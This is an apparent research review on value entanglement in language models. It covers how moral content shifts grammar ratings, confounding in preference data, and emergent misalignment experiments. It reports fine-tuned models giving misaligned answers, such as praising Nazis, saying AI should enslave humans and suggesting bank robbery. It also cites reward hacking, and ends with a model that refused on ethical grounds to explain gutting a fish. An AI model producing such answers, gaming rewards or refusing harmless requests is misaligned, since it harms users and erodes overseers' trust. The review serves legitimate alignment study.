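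Flipping could then help by cancelling the effects that removal leaves in place. Suppose a crime lowers the grammar rating by four points, two through the direction the researchers found and two by other routes. Removing the direction would leave a two-point penalty. Flipping it would add a two-point bonus that offsets this penalty. This would also explain why $a = 2$ gave clearer effects than $a = 1$. Another possibility is that flipped activations are so unusual that they have little effect on later layers, although the animal control is some evidence against general disruption.

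Researchers could test the cancellation account by raising $a$ gradually and measuring the correlation between the model's grammar ratings and moral content. If the account is right, the correlation should fall to zero near $a = 2$ and turn negative beyond it. In the February 2026 version of their preprint, Cho and colleagues say that removing and flipping the direction each improved grammar ratings, but the main figure shows results only for flipping. A reliable improvement from removal would be more direct evidence of interference, because the worked example predicts that improvement.

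### People's associations overlap too

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and others asked people to rate words on scales such as soft–hard and ugly–beautiful. Three dimensions captured much of the variation in the ratings: Evaluation (good or bad), Potency (strong or weak) and Activity (active or passive). Two recent studies looked for a similar structure in language models, comparing them with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on such scales.

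Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, examined the vectors that Gemma-3 models look up for each token before the first layer processes it. They built 28 scales, each a direction defined by ten pairs of opposites such as "kind" and "cruel", and scored 301 words on them. They then used principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of scales that capture the most variation. The first three components captured between 40% and 55% of the variance, compared with about 11% if all 28 scales had been independent. In all three models, the bad–good scale had the greatest weight in the first component. The components only partly matched Osgood's, since the second separated words like "plain" from words like "spicy" instead of weak from strong.

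Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found an even simpler structure in the middle layers of two Llama models from Meta. When they scored 360 words on 32 scales, three components explained more than 70% of the variance in the scores. Scores can correlate because of the words themselves, even if the directions for the scales don't overlap, so Kozlowski and Boutyline also analysed the 32 directions without the words. Three components still explained more than 45% of the variance in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% expected for independent directions.

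Both studies also tested steering, which adds a multiple of one direction to a word's vector. For example, one could make "winter" more beautiful and then ask the model whether it associates winter with kindness or cruelty. If the directions are unit vectors $f$ and $g$, adding $\alpha f$ necessarily changes the score along $g$ by $\alpha (f \cdot g)$, which is $\alpha$ times their cosine similarity. In the experiments, the model's answers on other scales also shifted in proportion to the cosine similarity, reaching about ten percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest Gemma-3 model.

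In the larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, the side effects were much weaker, but steering also had roughly a tenth as much effect on the attribute it was meant to change. The weaker side effects may therefore not reflect better separation between attributes. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the large model is harder to steer in general.

Neither study shows value entanglement as defined here, because people's ratings overlap too. Kozlowski and colleagues found that correlations between scales were lower in the embeddings than in the survey. The cosine similarities between directions still correlated at 0.76 with the corresponding correlations in people's ratings. The studies also can't show whether moral content distorts grammar scores, because single words have no grammar to rate.

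They do suggest how a model could resemble people in its associations but still make mistakes that people don't. People associate kindness with softness and beauty, and probably feel some general approval of a generous act. But they can set this aside when asked to count the errors in a sentence, and some models seem less able to do so.

Kozlowski and colleagues tried to make all the directions independent with whitening, an existing method that rescales the space so that its main directions of variation no longer correlate. Whitening reduced the side effects of steering, but it also lowered the agreement between the scores and human ratings by about 20% on average. Some of the overlap apparently carries real information about meaning, information that the orthogonal grammar and price sets do not contain.

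### Where the overlap comes from

Cho and colleagues trace the overlap partly to the many uses of "good" in ordinary text. The overlap plausibly starts early, because they found correlated scores even in versions of the three models that had only been trained to predict text. But the many uses of "good" can't fully explain it. The example sentences they give for the moral and grammar directions don't contain the word, and neither do the test sentences, so its uses would have to affect how models represent sentences without it. The explanation also fits price poorly, because a good price for a buyer is usually a low one.

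A general good–bad dimension, like Osgood's Evaluation, would explain more. When writers approve of something, they often describe it favourably in several respects at once, and a model could use a shared dimension to help predict such text. Kozlowski and colleagues cite an argument from early neural network research that overlap between related concepts lets a network generalise from one to another. A general good–bad dimension would link moral value to grammatical value but not to physical movement, which is the pattern found in OpenAI's embeddings. The ambiguity of "good" could be one source of this dimension. The dimension would not explain why the relation between morality and price reverses in the middle layers.

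Another proposal is that models have more concepts than dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, so a model with more concepts must let some overlap, which is called superposition. But the overlap can be very small, since two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. The embeddings that Kozlowski and colleagues studied have more than 1,000 dimensions, yet many of their pairs had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, in a pattern that followed human associations and that random crowding would not produce.

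In Cho and colleagues' figures for Gemma 3, grammar ratings correlated with human moral ratings at 0.41 in the 4B version and 0.40 in the much wider 27B version. If crowding were the main cause of entanglement, the wider model should be less entangled. Crowding could still contribute to the price results, where a cosine of only −0.1 might be enough to produce a strong negative correlation.

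## Why rewarding moral responses might change judgements of form

Cho and colleagues found overlap between moral and grammatical value even in models without any preference training. Such training might leave the overlap as it is. But there is an argument for expecting carry-over, so that rewarding a model for moral responses changes how it judges form. It has four premises:

1. Preference training fits one score to choices that people make for several reasons.
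2. Moral merit and good form share features inside the model, or they occur together in the training data.
3. An update on a moral comparison therefore moves the score of every response that has those features.
4. The trained model uses the same features when someone asks it about form alone.

There is good evidence that one score often has to serve several purposes, but much less evidence about what a trained model does when someone asks it only about form.

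### One score for several reasons

The contractors who trained InstructGPT weighed usefulness, truthfulness and harm when they ranked responses, but the reward model learned its single score only from those rankings. Training separate scores, for example one for helpfulness and one for safety, helps only if the data show what distinguishes the two.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested this with HH-RLHF, a public dataset with two parts. One part compares the helpfulness of responses to ordinary requests, and the other compares the harmlessness of responses to prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour. They used a version that adds synthetic labels, so that every pair of responses has a label for each objective. Their reward models received the objective along with the text.

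When each type of prompt was always paired with the same objective in training, as in the original data, all the models scored below 55% on unfamiliar pairings, where guessing would score 50%. One such pairing was judging which of two responses to a provocative prompt is more helpful. Accuracy rose when the training data included more of these pairings, and a model with a separate output for each objective then did better than one that took the objective as an extra input.

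If every comparison in the training data is decided on moral grounds alone, the reward model still gives scores to two responses that differ only in grammar. The training objective does not specify what those scores should be.

### Shared features and confounding

The evidence for shared features is strong in some models. Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings correlated at about 0.45 with people's moral ratings, while its moral ratings were almost unrelated to people's grammar ratings. Moral content therefore affects the model's judgements of grammar and not the reverse, as the argument requires. In the newer Qwen3 32B, however, grammar ratings hardly followed moral content, so the premise of shared features may be false for some models.

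Confounding in preference data could link the two even in a model with separate features. Here is an invented example.

| Prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| My neighbour's dog barks all night. | Suggests talking to the neighbour, in clear prose | Suggests poisoning the dog, in garbled prose |
| How do I find my ex's new address? | Declines and explains why, in clear prose | Explains how to trick a relative, in garbled prose |
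| Write a reference for a lazy employee. | Is honest and fair, in clear prose | Invents misconduct, in garbled prose |

All three choices are consistent with the rule "prefer the harmless response", the rule "prefer the clear response", and any mixture of the two. A thousand more pairs like these would not help distinguish the rules, but a few pairs in which the harmless response is the less clear one would.

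| Added pair | What the choice reveals |
|---|---|
| Clear advice to talk to the neighbour, or garbled advice to do so | Whether clarity matters when the responses are morally equal |
| Garbled advice to talk to the neighbour, or garbled advice to poison the dog | Whether harm matters when the responses are equally unclear |
| Garbled advice to talk to the neighbour, or clear advice to poison the dog | Which matters more when they conflict |

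A rater who picks the garbled but harmless advice in the conflicting pair weighs harm more heavily than clarity, but this pair alone doesn't show whether clarity has any weight.

Real data are less extreme, but features of good responses still occur together. In UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a correlation of 0.63 between scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They built training sets with different correlations between these two qualities and set the preferences by a fixed formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They tested the reward models trained on these sets on new pairs, where the correlation was either the same as in training or negative.

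| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on data like the training data would see a drop of less than two points and might miss the problem. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes a similar ceiling for standard reward models, in which extra comparisons mainly reinforced their reliance on the wrong features. The paper's method, which uses people's stated reasons for their choices, kept improving with more data.

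It is less clear whether unlimited data would solve the problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that it could in their experiment, because the data included every combination of the two qualities. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) finds that reliance on irrelevant features can persist however many comparisons there are. These results are compatible. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and the model measures the reasons for them perfectly, enough varied data will reduce the weight of an irrelevant feature to zero. But if the model measures harm imperfectly, good prose can remain useful evidence that a response is harmless. In the simulations in *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), the model likewise receives only noisy signs of the quality that determines the choice.

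Both papers propose adding ties, which are pairs that differ only in the irrelevant feature and whose winner is picked at random. The clear and garbled versions of the advice to talk to the neighbour would be a tie if the aim were to train on moral preferences alone. They would not be a tie for a general assistant, since users have good reason to want clear advice.

An experiment in *Selective Tie Learning* comes close to moral training with a confounded formal feature. Moya, Matlia and their co-authors took 5,000 pairs of one safe and one unsafe response, with the safe one always preferred, and added blue diamond emojis, nearly always more of them to the safe response. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on these pairs and some ties, then tested it on pairs that mostly had more emojis in the unsafe response. The model ranked the safe response higher in 59.3% of test pairs when trained with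 500 randomly chosen ties, and in 68.4% when trained with the 500 ties to which an earlier version of the model had given the largest score gaps.

Even this controlled dataset left morality confounded with overall quality, because it included only pairs in which the same response was labelled both safer and better. It did exclude pairs whose responses came from two different models. This removes one likely source of confounding, since a stronger model may write responses that are both safer and more fluent.

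To construct ties, someone has to judge that two responses are equal in the respect that matters. In the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the method, a commenter pointed out that raters may only be able to judge what looks good on careful inspection. The reply was that ties indeed can't take a model beyond that standard, but can reduce its reliance on cruder cues. If good prose makes a response seem kinder even to careful raters, the pairs they call morally equal will contain the same bias.

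### What models infer from confounded preferences

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests which explanation models favour when a value and a surface feature explain a person's choices equally well. A prompt describes a user choosing between AI agents. In one legal example, the first agent adapts to its users and tries to avoid harming anyone, while the second never varies its method and corrects its past errors. The prompt includes 5, 20 or 40 choices in which the user prefers the adaptive agent that avoids harm.

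The test question then swaps the surface features, so that the agent that avoids harm always uses the same method and the agent that corrects errors adapts. A model that predicts the user will choose the agent that avoids harm has generalised from the value. The values include duties such as honesty and justice, and the surface features include formal or informal language.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta gave about 105,000 usable answers. They generalised from the value only 30% of the time, and every model was below the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did slightly worse overall, though not in every family. The rate fell from 37% to 24% between the small and large Llama 3 models, but rose from 34% to 40% between Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and the larger Gemini 2.0 Flash.

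Forty examples helped no more than five did. Explicitly telling the models to generalise from the value raised the overall rate only to 0.33, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25.

An answer based on the surface feature isn't necessarily wrong, since the examples support both explanations. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value-based prediction is not always the reasonable one. In a separate check, people predicted the value-based choice in 91% of trials, but they had been told which value the user preferred, so that figure is not a human baseline for the 30%. Models also did well when told which values the options expressed, which suggests that the difficulty was recognising the value from the examples.

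The benchmark tests whether models learn values or surface features, not whether moral training changes grammar ratings. The models learned only from examples in the prompt, not from fine-tuning, and the newest dates from April 2025. The surface features were also meant to be neutral, with neither option better in form. If fine-tuning has the same bias towards surface features, a reward model trained on data where the moral choice is also the better written one would learn to reward good prose.

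### What one update does

One can work out the effect of a single update exactly if the reward is a weighted sum of features:

$$r(x) = w \cdot f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ lists the features of response $x$ and $w$ lists their weights. Take a moral pair, in which two responses are equally well written but one is morally better, and let $m$ be the better response's features minus the other's. The gap between their scores is $w \cdot m$, and the training penalty is $-\log \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot m)$. The gradient of this penalty with respect to the weights is $-(1 - \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot m))\,m$. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, so with step size $\eta$ the new weights are

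$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,(1 - \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot m))\,m$$

Now take a purely formal pair, two morally equal responses of which one is better written, with feature difference $g$. Its score gap changes from $w \cdot g$ to $w_{\text{new}} \cdot g$, a change of

$$\eta\,(1 - \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot m))\,(m \cdot g)$$

The middle factor is the probability the model assigns to the wrong choice in the moral pair, so pairs it already gets right have little effect. The last factor measures how much the moral differences overlap with the differences in form.

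Suppose the step size is 0.1, all weights start at zero, and $m$ and $g$ have length 1 and a cosine of 0.4. One training step on the moral pair then raises the score gap of the formal pair by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02. With a cosine of 0 the gap stays the same, and with a negative cosine the better-written response's score falls relative to the other's.

A change of 0.02 is small, but the changes add up. If training continues on moral pairs with the same difference $m$, the formal gap stays at 0.4 times the moral gap. After roughly 80 updates the moral gap reaches 2, and the model gives the morally better response a probability of 88%. The formal gap is then 0.8, so the model gives the better-written response a probability of 69%, although no comparison rewarded good writing.

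Suppose the model is trained on the confounded pairs about the dog, the address and the reference. It has one feature for harmlessness and another for clarity, with no overlap, and each preferred response is one point higher on both than the rejected one. By the same formula, every update raises both weights equally, so the model gives the same score to a garbled harmless response and a clear harmful one.

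Confounding can even teach a model to reward bad form. Suppose half the winning responses are one point better morally than the losing ones but one point worse in form, and the other half are three points better morally and one point better in form. The first update raises only the moral weight, because the differences in form average out to zero. The model then predicts the winner less confidently in the pairs with the smaller moral difference, so those pairs influence the next update more and push the weight on good form below zero.

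The effect described so far comes from particular pairs, and the rest of the training data may counteract it. Suppose $m$ is (1, 0) and $g$ is about (0.4, 0.92), which gives the same cosine of 0.4 as before. The weights (0.84, −0.37) then give the formal pair a gap of zero and the moral pair a gap of 0.84. A reward model can therefore reward morality without rewarding form even if their features overlap, so overlap alone doesn't determine what a fully trained reward model will do. Adding formal ties to the training data would push the model towards weights like these.

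For linear rewards, *Selective Tie Learning* predicts how adding one tie changes the model's reliance on irrelevant features after the other weights have readjusted. Moya, Matlia and their co-authors tested the predictions by adding single ties to sets of 1,000 comparisons and retraining. The predictions had a relative error of 4.2% and the right sign in 99.8% of cases. As the theory predicted, some ties increased the reliance they were supposed to reduce.

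Real reward models are not linear, because training also changes the features. For a small update, the formula still holds approximately, with $m$ and $g$ replaced by the gradients of the two score gaps with respect to all the model's parameters. The effect then depends on the overlap between these gradients. Cho and colleagues measured overlap in activations, which is relevant but does not give the size of the effect.

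### From the reward for form to the rating of form

Rewarding good form is different from rating it. A company could pay writers more for good grammar without changing anyone's opinion about which sentences are grammatical. The derivation shows how moral training can change what a model rewards, but value entanglement concerns whether the model's grammar ratings depend on moral content.

Suppose the model rates grammar with a separate set of weights $u$, the grammar read-out, so that the rating is $u \cdot f(x)$. Two sentences with equally good grammar that differ morally by $m$ then get ratings that differ by $u \cdot m$, which is zero for a fair rater.

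| What training changes | Reward for good form, $w \cdot g$ | Effect of morality on the grammar rating, $u \cdot m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reward weights $w$ | Can change | Stays the same |
| Only the features $f$ | Can change | Can change |
| Only the grammar read-out $u$ | Stays the same | Can change |

For example, suppose the grammar read-out is (0, 1) and the moral difference is (1, 0), so morality has no effect on the grammar rating. If training shifts the features so that the moral difference becomes (1, 0.3), a sentence about a crime will get a grammar rating 0.3 points lower than an equally well-formed sentence about a good deed, whatever the reward weights are.

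Preference-based fine-tuning normally changes much more than the reward weights, so rewarding moral responses could change how a model judges form. In the classic method, a distortion in the reward model reaches the language model only through scores, so the language model might learn to write more polished prose without rating other people's sentences any differently. Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, so it can change the language model's own features more directly.

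Models may use moral features when they rate form, since altering the moral direction in Qwen2.5 7B improved its grammar ratings. But a model can also learn to ignore moral information when rating grammar, as Qwen3 32B apparently does.

Cho and colleagues suggest that preference training could increase entanglement because the model may come to represent two kinds of text more similarly if both lead to high rewards. This seems more likely with mixed preferences, which reward both kindness and good prose, than with purely moral ones. If form is unrelated to reward in the training data, this mechanism would not make the model represent good prose more like kindness. Training on moral preferences alone could then cause less entanglement than ordinary preference training.

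If preference training generally increased entanglement, models should show more overlap after instruction training than before it. Cho and colleagues found about the same amount before and after. However, instruction training combines many kinds of data, and some of it may teach a model to judge grammar more carefully, which could have offset an increase caused by moral preferences.

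## What training experiments show about carry-over

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on moral preferences alone and then measured how its ratings of form changed.

The closest match is *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of models that learn to argue about moral dilemmas using rewards they give themselves. It tracks 101 features of style, including layout, syntax and stance, and counts a change only if it recurs in all three training runs. However, it measures these features in the models' own answers and doesn't use them to test how the models rate other texts. The study's other tests concern moral judgement, such as whether a verdict stays the same when the two options swap places.

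### Before and after instruction training

Cho and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, use rating scales poorly, so the comparison covers only the internal scores for morality, grammar and price. The three scores were correlated in both versions of every model.

The table shows how much the correlations differed between the two versions. Each comparison is at a single layer. The z values come from Steiger's test, which compares correlations measured on the same items. A z value above 1.96 is statistically significant.

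| Model | Morality and grammar | Morality and price |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.09 (z = 0.79) | 0.05 (z = 0.67) |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.15 (z = 3.46) | 0.58 (z = 5.00) |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 1.07 (z = 8.15) | 1.31 (z = 7.58) |

Cho and colleagues describe entanglement as equal with and without instruction training, but that fits only Qwen2.5 7B. For Mistral-Small 24B, the two correlations at one layer are 1.07 apart. Correlations range from −1 to 1, so these two must have opposite signs (they could be 0.60 and −0.47, for example). If the printed figures are right, moral and grammar scores rose together at that layer in one version of the model and moved in opposite directions in the other. The figures give the size of each difference but not its direction, so they don't show whether instruction training strengthened or weakened the link.

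Even for Qwen2.5 7B, the result doesn't show that the two versions are equal. Dividing the difference of 0.09 by its z value gives a standard error of roughly 0.11, so the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.3. With 68 sentences, the test could easily miss a moderate change.

The base models show that entanglement can arise without preference training, but not whether preference training increases it. Suppose a base model has a correlation of 0.30. That measurement would be the same whether later training on moral preferences raised the correlation to 0.50 or left it unchanged. The instruction-tuned version doesn't isolate the effect either, because it was also trained on other data.

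### Insecure code and wrong answers

Fine-tuning experiments isolate causes better, because researchers can train copies of one model on datasets that differ in a single respect. The best-known examples concern emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw and no comment or warning. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to coding, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of the misaligned answers praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AI should enslave humans.

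Models did not behave like this when they were trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code in response to users who explicitly asked for it, for example for educational purposes. Betley and colleagues also trained models to comply with harmful requests, and these models complied without becoming broadly misaligned. The original insecure-code models, by contrast, usually refused explicit harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent ones.

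The educational control matters because insecure code is both technically poor and a wrong to the user who trusts it. The code in the control was just as poor, so poor quality alone can't cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the assistant appears to have. If so, the experiment mainly shows one kind of moral failing leading to others, and provides little evidence about links between moral and non-moral value.

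The size of the effect depends on the model and the question format. Misaligned answers were almost absent in weaker recent models but reached about 50% in GPT-4.1. They also became more common when Betley and colleagues asked for answers formatted as Python code, which resembled the training data. Format could also affect tests of carry-over to ratings. A model trained on moral dilemmas might show no change on a −10 to +10 grammar scale but judge form differently when comparing two responses to a dilemma.

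A wrong answer to a maths problem is closer to a purely non-moral fault. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight areas, including maths, science, health and car maintenance. All eight datasets caused a similar degree of misalignment, while correct answers in the same areas did not. When asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. But giving wrong answers to someone who relies on them can look like deception, so these data also mix moral and non-moral faults.

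Another of their experiments is closer to preference training. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write its own answers, and a model judge rewarded the inaccurate ones. The model therefore learned from a score for each answer, with no examples of bad conduct to imitate. Misalignment still appeared in many of the areas they tested. Rewarding inaccuracy can evidently change a model's moral conduct, which makes it more plausible that rewarding moral conduct could change its other behaviour.

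Like value entanglement, emergent misalignment doesn't require preference training. Betley and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code. It answered every question with code, so they placed their questions inside the code of a web application. Unlike a base model trained on secure code, it often gave misaligned answers, and it did so more often than the instruction-tuned version. They advise caution about the exact rates, because harmful answers are hard to distinguish from insecure code in this setting. For example, a line of code that displays "join my cult" could be either. Wang and colleagues found similar effects in a version of GPT-4o that had other post-training but no safety training.

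### Unpopular tastes

Tastes in music or architecture are more clearly non-moral than unsafe code or bad medical advice. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on open-ended questions about taste, each answered with an unpopular preference. The answers were harmless and did not go against the user's requests. The fine-tuned model still gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the questions from the original work on insecure code.

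As a control, Woodruff trained models on popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and just as forcefully. These caused notably less misalignment than unpopular preferences. Unpopular preferences still caused misalignment when the answers were longer, explained the preference and expressed it mildly. The pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Neither expressing a preference nor using a blunt tone is therefore enough to explain the effect. However, language models, not people, confirmed that the preferences were unpopular.

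Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 5,000 examples of unpopular preferences. They also trained a copy on 200 harmless question-and-answer pairs on scatological topics such as manure or medical stool samples. Each trained model answered eight questions 150 times each, and GPT-4o mini scored the answers for coherence and alignment. Of the 918 coherent answers from the model trained on unpopular preferences, 54 were misaligned, as were 47 of the 1,039 coherent answers from the model trained on scatological data.

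| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | GPT-4o | about 20% |
| Insecure code | GPT-4.1 | about 50% |
| Unpopular preferences | GPT-4.1 | 15.9% |
| Unpopular preferences | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.9% |
| Scatological answers | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.5% |

The rates come from different studies and are only roughly comparable. When Gupta and colleagues used GPT-5 mini instead of GPT-4o mini to rescore the same answers from the model trained on unpopular preferences, the rate rose from 3.7% to 8.0%. With GPT-4o mini, counting scores that fell exactly on the thresholds raised it from 3.7% to 9.6%. The 5.9% in the table comes from a weighted average of the judge's possible scores, which is less sensitive to such choices. The gap between 5.9% and 4.5% could easily be due to chance, since their rough 95% intervals are 4.4% to 7.4% and 3.3% to 5.8%.

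These experiments run from non-moral training to moral conduct, the reverse of the question about moral training and judgements of form. There is a mathematical reason to think that the reverse direction is informative. As with the score gaps of a reward model, the effect of a small update depends on the overlap between two gradients. If $A$ and $B$ are the training penalties for two kinds of answer, a step of size $\eta$ that reduces $A$ changes $B$ by approximately

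$$-\eta \, \nabla A \cdot \nabla B$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the gradient. Swapping $A$ and $B$ gives the same number. If a step towards unpopular tastes reduces the penalty for harmful answers by 0.02, then a step of the same size towards harmful answers reduces the penalty for unpopular tastes by 0.02. This holds only for small steps from the same starting point, so long training runs may not be symmetric.

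Woodruff ran his experiment because he had observed an effect in the other direction. Models trained on medical disinformation, lies or reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) tended to prefer unpopular art, music and atmospheres, and were far more willing to state such preferences. This is the closest evidence that moral training changes non-moral evaluation. But the training rewarded bad conduct instead of good, and Woodruff asked the models what they liked, not how well made something was. The gradients for rating grammar may overlap very little with those for stating tastes.

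### Shared directions, personas or disturbance

There are three main explanations for why narrow training spreads, and they have different implications for judgements of form.

Cho and colleagues hypothesise that training generalises across kinds of harmfulness because the model already represents the corresponding kinds of value close together, so training that shifts one would also shift the others. They plan to test this. The hypothesis fits the finding that training on either unpopular tastes or harmful conduct can lead to the other. A general good–bad dimension like Osgood's Evaluation could link them.

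However, the models that most entangle morality with grammar are not obviously the ones most prone to emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues mention research that found emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B, whose grammar ratings had almost no correlation with people's moral ratings. This suggests that a model can link different kinds of harmful conduct without linking morality and grammar much. The evidence is not decisive, because Qwen3-32B still has some internal overlap between morality and grammar.

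Wang and colleagues favour an explanation based on personas. A language model learns from text by many kinds of authors and characters, and can produce text typical of any of them. Training it to give bad advice may make it answer more like a character who gives bad advice, and such a character also does other bad things. This explains the educational control well. A helpful teacher and a saboteur could supply the same insecure code, but only the saboteur would supply it unasked and without warning.

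Wang and colleagues looked for personas inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 with large increases in activity after fine-tuning on incorrect answers. They then steered the model along each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective represented what they call a toxic persona. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers. Some of the reasoning models also mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

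Later research supports parts of this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that harmful fine-tuning amplified features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for the origins of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant subspace of activations before any harmful fine-tuning, which makes the subspace more likely to be a cause of the behaviour than a by-product. The paper also reports a test that separates persona from style, which earlier studies of activations had found entangled. If the two are separable, a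 model's persona can change without changing how it handles style.

Researchers disagree about what happens to the personas. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different personas apart, rather than just moving the assistant towards a harmful one. The paper proposes testing this by training a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve how its personas answer questionnaires. If the assistant still became harmful, the loss of distinct personas could not be necessary for that change.

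The remaining explanation is that any unusual training data can disturb a model, for example by making it forget some of its earlier training. Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers should rule this out before attributing misalignment to a more specific cause. Their own results make it a serious possibility for small models. Training on a few hundred harmless answers about manure and similar subjects had nearly the same effect as training on thousands of examples of unpopular tastes. Both rates of misalignment were similar to the 4.01% that an earlier study found after training on misaligned code. Only 918 of the 1,200 answers from the model trained on unpopular preferences were coherent enough to include.

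Woodruff's control with popular preferences doesn't fully rule out this explanation. Popular preferences are also more predictable, so the two datasets probably differed in how unusual their answers were as well as in taste. The educational control has the same weakness, because insecure code is less surprising when the user has asked for it. A better control would use answers that are just as improbable under the original model but are unrelated to bad taste or bad conduct.

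Other results are harder to explain by disturbance alone. Base models became misaligned even though they had no safety training to forget. If general damage were the main cause, we would expect weaker models to be affected at least as much as GPT-4.1, but they hardly became misaligned at all. Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment after training on subtly wrong answers than on absurdly wrong ones. However, they note that training on absurd answers produced more satirical responses, which they counted as incoherent.

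At regular intervals during fine-tuning, Betley and colleagues measured the probability that a Qwen model gave to misaligned choices. It changed rapidly in roughly the first 40 steps, whether the training code was secure or insecure. After that, it kept rising with insecure code but levelled off or fell with secure code. This suggests that fine-tuning on code of any kind may cause a general disturbance early on, followed by a more specific effect that depends on whether the code was harmful.

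The three explanations lead to different predictions for a model trained to prefer morally good responses. These predictions are inferences, since the researchers did not test them.

| Explanation | What should happen to grammar ratings |
|---|---|
| Shared value directions | They change most in models whose moral and grammar features overlapped before training |
| Inferred persona | They change if the persona would rate grammar differently |
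| General disturbance | They become noisier, and equally unusual non-moral training has the same effect |

The persona explanation doesn't necessarily imply more entanglement. A model with a kind persona might give everyone generous grammar ratings, which would raise the average without tying the ratings more closely to moral content. A stern moralist persona might mark down sentences about crimes, while a conscientious editor persona would rate only the grammar. General disturbance could make entanglement look weaker by adding noise to the grammar ratings.

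The evidence for personas is the most direct, because researchers changed the relevant features and the misaligned behaviour changed with them. But it doesn't rule out shared value directions. A toxic persona is a direction in activation space, and it could partly represent a general preference for bad things over good ones. Disturbance remains a plausible explanation for the low rates in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gupta and colleagues say their results don't distinguish between disturbance, personas and other causes.

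### Whether the link is welcome

When the insecure-code result first appeared in February 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be disastrous for humanity, suggested that it might be good news. He saw it as a sign that good things were becoming entangled inside models. If writing secure code, telling the truth and wishing people well are linked, training a model to do one of them well might improve the others, and developers would not need to specify everything they value separately.

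Some of the repair experiments support this. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and eliminated the misalignment by fine-tuning it on 200 benign examples. Even benign data unrelated to alignment could have this effect. But the model had behaved well before it was trained on insecure code, so the fine-tuning may only have restored its earlier state. A stronger test would be to train a base model to behave well in one area and measure its behaviour in others. If good behaviour spread less easily than bad behaviour does, that would count against Yudkowsky's suggestion.

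Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on a book about the dangers of superintelligence, were later more guarded in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*. They call the result a minor positive update because it suggests that relatively weak AI systems may be more useful than they had expected, but they give two reasons why it would not help much with a superintelligence.

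The direction a model has learned for goodness probably doesn't match actual goodness. Many things correlate with goodness in ordinary situations but not in others, and a superintelligence that pushed the world hard in the learned direction would find the situations where they diverge. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the direction might give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. They also point to models that treat harmless requests as wrong, such as one that declined on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish.

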